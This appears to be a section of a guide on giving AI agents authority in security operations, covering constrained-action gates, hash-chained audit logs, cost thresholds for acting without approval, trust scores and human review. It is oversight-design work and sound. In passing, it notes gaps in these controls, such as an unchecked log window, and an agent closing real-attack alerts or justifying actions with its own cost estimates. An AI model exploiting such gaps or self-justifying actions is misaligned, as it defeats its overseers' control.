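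*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built for a SOC that limits an agent to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user. The agent never writes a command itself. Ordinary software checks that the target has the right form, such as a valid network address, and inserts it into a prepared command.

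In a live test with 54 alerts from three kinds of attack, the agent proposed 41 actions. The 36 proposals to block a password-guesser's address were correct. One proposal, to stop a process, named the wrong kind of target, and the software would have rejected it. In the third attack, an intruder was using a valid account. The researchers expected the agent to disable the account, but it proposed four times to block the intruder's address instead. Blocking an address was on the list of permitted actions, but the intruder could have logged in from another address. The researchers required approval for every action and carried none out, so the test provides little evidence about the effects on a working network.

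Writing good rules is difficult too. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for customer-service agents. One policy required agents to authenticate the customer before any action. The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a shop because the rules could not work. With the surviving rules in force, policy violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's changes to bookings and other records.

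Enforcement does not always make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions could raise the number of tasks completed, because a bad change to a database can make the rest of a task impossible. Yu and colleagues cite its result for one small model, which completed 42.0% of airline tasks with enforcement, up from 29.6%.

### Tamper-evident logs

After an incident, the buyer needs to know what the agent proposed and what the gate allowed. If the vendor keeps the log, the buyer also needs a way to tell whether someone has edited it.

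A common method uses a hash function, H, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the record changes the fingerprint, and finding another record with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Suppose an agent closes an alert in March, and in June the firm learns that the alert was for a real attack. If someone changes "closed" to "escalated" in the March record, that record's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A buyer who saved a fingerprint in April can recalculate the chain and see that the saved fingerprint no longer matches.

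A vendor who holds the only copy of the log could change a record and recalculate the whole chain, so the buyer should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere the vendor cannot reach. If the example SOC does this every hour, someone could still rewrite records added since the last saved fingerprint undetected, but those records cover at most about 420 alerts.

The chain proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries since the buyer saved the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. A false statement that the agent checked VirusTotal would remain in the log. To look for missing entries, the buyer can compare the log with records from other systems, such as the list of isolations in the software that carries them out.

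Suresh and Gao partly address completeness by putting the log entry's number in the signed permit, which ties each permitted action to a record of the decision. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent whose cryptographically secured log records the policy version, the evidence cited, the stated confidence and any human approval. Risk officers who reviewed that system reportedly valued the log more than any other part.

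### When to act without approval

Fixed rules determine which actions the agent may take, but the SOC still has to decide how likely an attack must be before the agent takes one. Let p be the probability that the alert concerns an attack, C the cost of a needless action and L the loss from inaction if the attack is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

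p > C / (C + L)

This assumes that the action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, L should be half as large.

When a reviewer is available, the alternative to acting at once is waiting for approval. L is then only the extra loss that the attacker causes during the wait. Suppose an intrusion costs £20,000 if nobody responds and £2,000 more if the response comes 20 minutes late. (All of these amounts are invented, and the calculation ignores the reviewer's time.)

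| Action | Cost if needless | Threshold with no reviewer | Threshold with a reviewer 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | £200 | 1% | 9% |
| Isolate the payments server | £80,000 | 80% | 98% |

When nobody is on duty, the agent should isolate a workstation on fairly weak evidence. But if someone can answer within 20 minutes, it should almost never isolate the payments server without asking first.

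The formula treats each action separately, which can be misleading. In the example SOC, 1.9% of escalated alerts concern attacks, which is above the 1% threshold. An agent with no other information about each alert would therefore isolate a workstation for each of the 509 daily escalations. The disruption would cost far more than £200 per machine well before the agent had isolated that many. The limit of five isolations an hour prevents this.

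The firm should set C and L itself, because an agent that supplied its own estimates could justify almost any action. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) lists what an agent should weigh when choosing a containment action, including data security, system availability, business continuity and the likely results of inaction, such as ransomware spreading to nearby machines. The firm could use this list to estimate C and L.

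#### Overconfident probabilities

The threshold is useful only if the agent's probabilities are roughly right. Suppose the agent assigns a 95% chance of attack to each alert in a group about the payments server, but only 60% of them are attacks. With no reviewer available, the agent isolates the server because 95% is above the 80% threshold. Isolating it has an expected cost of 0.4 × £80,000 = £32,000, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.6 × £20,000 = £12,000. The agent's overconfidence costs the firm an average of £20,000 per alert. The same error would not change the agent's decision for a workstation, because 60% and 95% are both far above the 1% threshold.

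An agent that is too confident a workstation alert is harmless can make expensive mistakes. If it estimates a 0.2% chance of attack when the true chance is 3%, it leaves the machine connected. The expected loss is then £600, compared with £194 for isolating the machine.

To check the agent's probabilities, a buyer can group past alerts by the probability the agent gave and count how many in each group were attacks. People who have not seen those probabilities should decide which alerts were attacks.

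### Authority by alert type and action

An agent may handle malware alerts well but login alerts poorly, and isolating a laptop is much less risky than disabling an administrator's account. A buyer should therefore grant authority separately for each combination of alert type and action.

One useful way to sort an agent's actions is by whether they can be undone. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) separates low-risk actions, which engineers have tested how to undo, from high-risk ones with lasting side effects. *SENTINEL-RL* uses three tiers: the agent takes the least risky actions on its own, takes reversible ones such as quarantining an inbox after a second agent has checked its reasoning, and needs human approval to disconnect a computer. The example rules let an agent isolate workstations on its own, which is defensible only because the isolation ends automatically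 and never affects a server.

The evidence should match the authority. Wrongly closing an alert means missing an attack, so permission to close alerts depends on recall. Wrongly isolating a machine interrupts someone's work, so permission to isolate depends on the share of proposed isolations that concern real attacks. For malware alerts on workstations, the steps might be:

| Authority | Evidence before granting it | Reason to withdraw it |
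|---|---|---|
| Recommend a verdict | A trial on the buyer's past alerts | Many verdicts on stored alerts change after an update |
| Close alerts, subject to audit | 59 varied planted attacks caught without a miss | A confirmed miss, or a running score of 20 on planted attacks |
| Isolate after approval | Tests of every combination of inputs to the gate, and of the release | A forbidden action gets through, or a release fails |
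| Isolate without approval, within the four rules | At least 10 of the last 50 proposals confirmed as attacks | The confirmed share drops too low, or the vendor releases an untested version |

Ten correct proposals out of 50 would be enough for workstations, because the 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 33%, which is above the 9% threshold. For the payments server, even 50 out of 50 would not be enough, because the interval extends down to 93% and the threshold is 98%. The agent would need just over 150 correct proposals in a row, and no firm wants that many attacks on its payments server, so people should keep control of that action.

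The gate can withdraw some authority automatically. In Suresh and Gao's system, each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, which falls by 30% after every refused request or other anomaly. By default, the agent loses permission to change anything after two anomalies in a row and loses all its permissions after three. Under their formula, it takes 79 normal results to make up for one anomaly. But the score falls only when the software or its operators notice a problem. An agent that closes alerts about real attacks without being noticed would keep a high score, so the buyer still needs audits and planted attacks.

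A firm can realistically withdraw an agent's authority only if people can take over the work. If malware alerts make up a tenth of the example SOC's queue, withdrawing the agent's permission to close them gives analysts up to 1,000 more alerts a day, or 83 hours of work at five minutes each. A firm that has cut staff in line with the agent's workload may be unable to withdraw authority even when the evidence justifies it.

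### Sublime Security's levels and public guidance

*Trust, Then Autonomy*, a framework from the vendor Sublime Security, was presented in May 2026. It argues that the customer grants autonomy over time on the basis of evidence, and that nobody can buy full autonomy as a product feature. Sublime Security's guide for buyers pairs each of five levels with a type of evidence and a form of human control:

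| Level | What the AI does | Main evidence | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Supplies information | Benchmark results | Records of decisions |
| 2. Guided | Recommends actions | Repeatable evaluations | Approval of every action |
| 3. Supervised | Acts within set limits | Test attacks on the AI itself | Later review |
| 4. Conditional | Acts alone in well-tested situations | Monitoring of the model | Detecting errors and reversing them |
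| 5. Full autonomy | Acts alone in all well-understood situations | Testing at level 4 | Not applicable |

The framework gives sensible advice about who should grant authority, and it includes questions for buyers about how much damage a wrong decision at three in the morning could do and how to reverse it. However, it sets no numerical standards, so a buyer cannot tell how many missed attacks should keep an agent at level 3. Level 5 is also hard to justify, because attackers and products keep changing and good results at level 4 cannot make later human control unnecessary. Sublime Security sells agents that it says can move up these levels, which gives it an interest in having a top level to reach.

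Existing guidance and standards cover parts of the problem. According to Koutidis and colleagues, guidance on industrial control systems from NIST, the American standards agency, limits automated containment to actions that operators have vetted, and the international standard IEC 62443 follows the same principle. Their system applies this principle to a language model by restricting it to a short list of permitted actions. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers incident handling and audit records, and *SENTINEL-RL* matches its log to those requirements.

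Neither of these uses of NIST's guidance gives a buyer a standard for missed attacks. Elastic finds similar gaps in three other frameworks. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to monitor performance but sets no minimum precision. DORA, the European Union's law on digital resilience in finance, requires testing but does not specify how to test systems whose answers vary. The EU's AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems but has no criteria specific to autonomous security agents. Elastic sells monitoring software, so it benefits if buyers think they should start measuring now. Still, a buyer who wants numerical standards for an agent will probably have to set them.

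### The cost of human approval

Requiring human approval slows the response to an attack, and it may not provide much protection. Elastic reports Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests, and that experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new ones. The 93% alone does not prove that users were careless, because that many requests may have been reasonable. According to Elastic, Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its approval system was losing its value as a safeguard, and redesigned it.

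Elastic suggests measuring how long reviewers take and whether they open the evidence. A reviewer who approves every proposal in three seconds is probably not checking them. A more direct test is to plant wrong proposals among the real ones, as airports plant pictures of weapons in baggage scans, and count how many the reviewers approve. The gate must block the planted proposals even if someone approves them.

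Whether requiring approval is worth the cost depends on the action. Suppose the agent proposes 50 workstation isolations a day, and 10 of them concern real attacks. A perfect reviewer would save £8,000 by preventing the 40 needless isolations, but delaying the ten justified isolations by 20 minutes each would cost £20,000 in total. For the payments server, even a poor reviewer would save more than the delays cost. If half the proposals are needless and the reviewer stops only one in ten of those, approval saves an average of £4,000 per proposal and costs £1,000 in delay. A perfect reviewer would save £40,000 per proposal. Reviewers are also more likely to be careful if they have only two server proposals to read that day, without another 50 for workstations.
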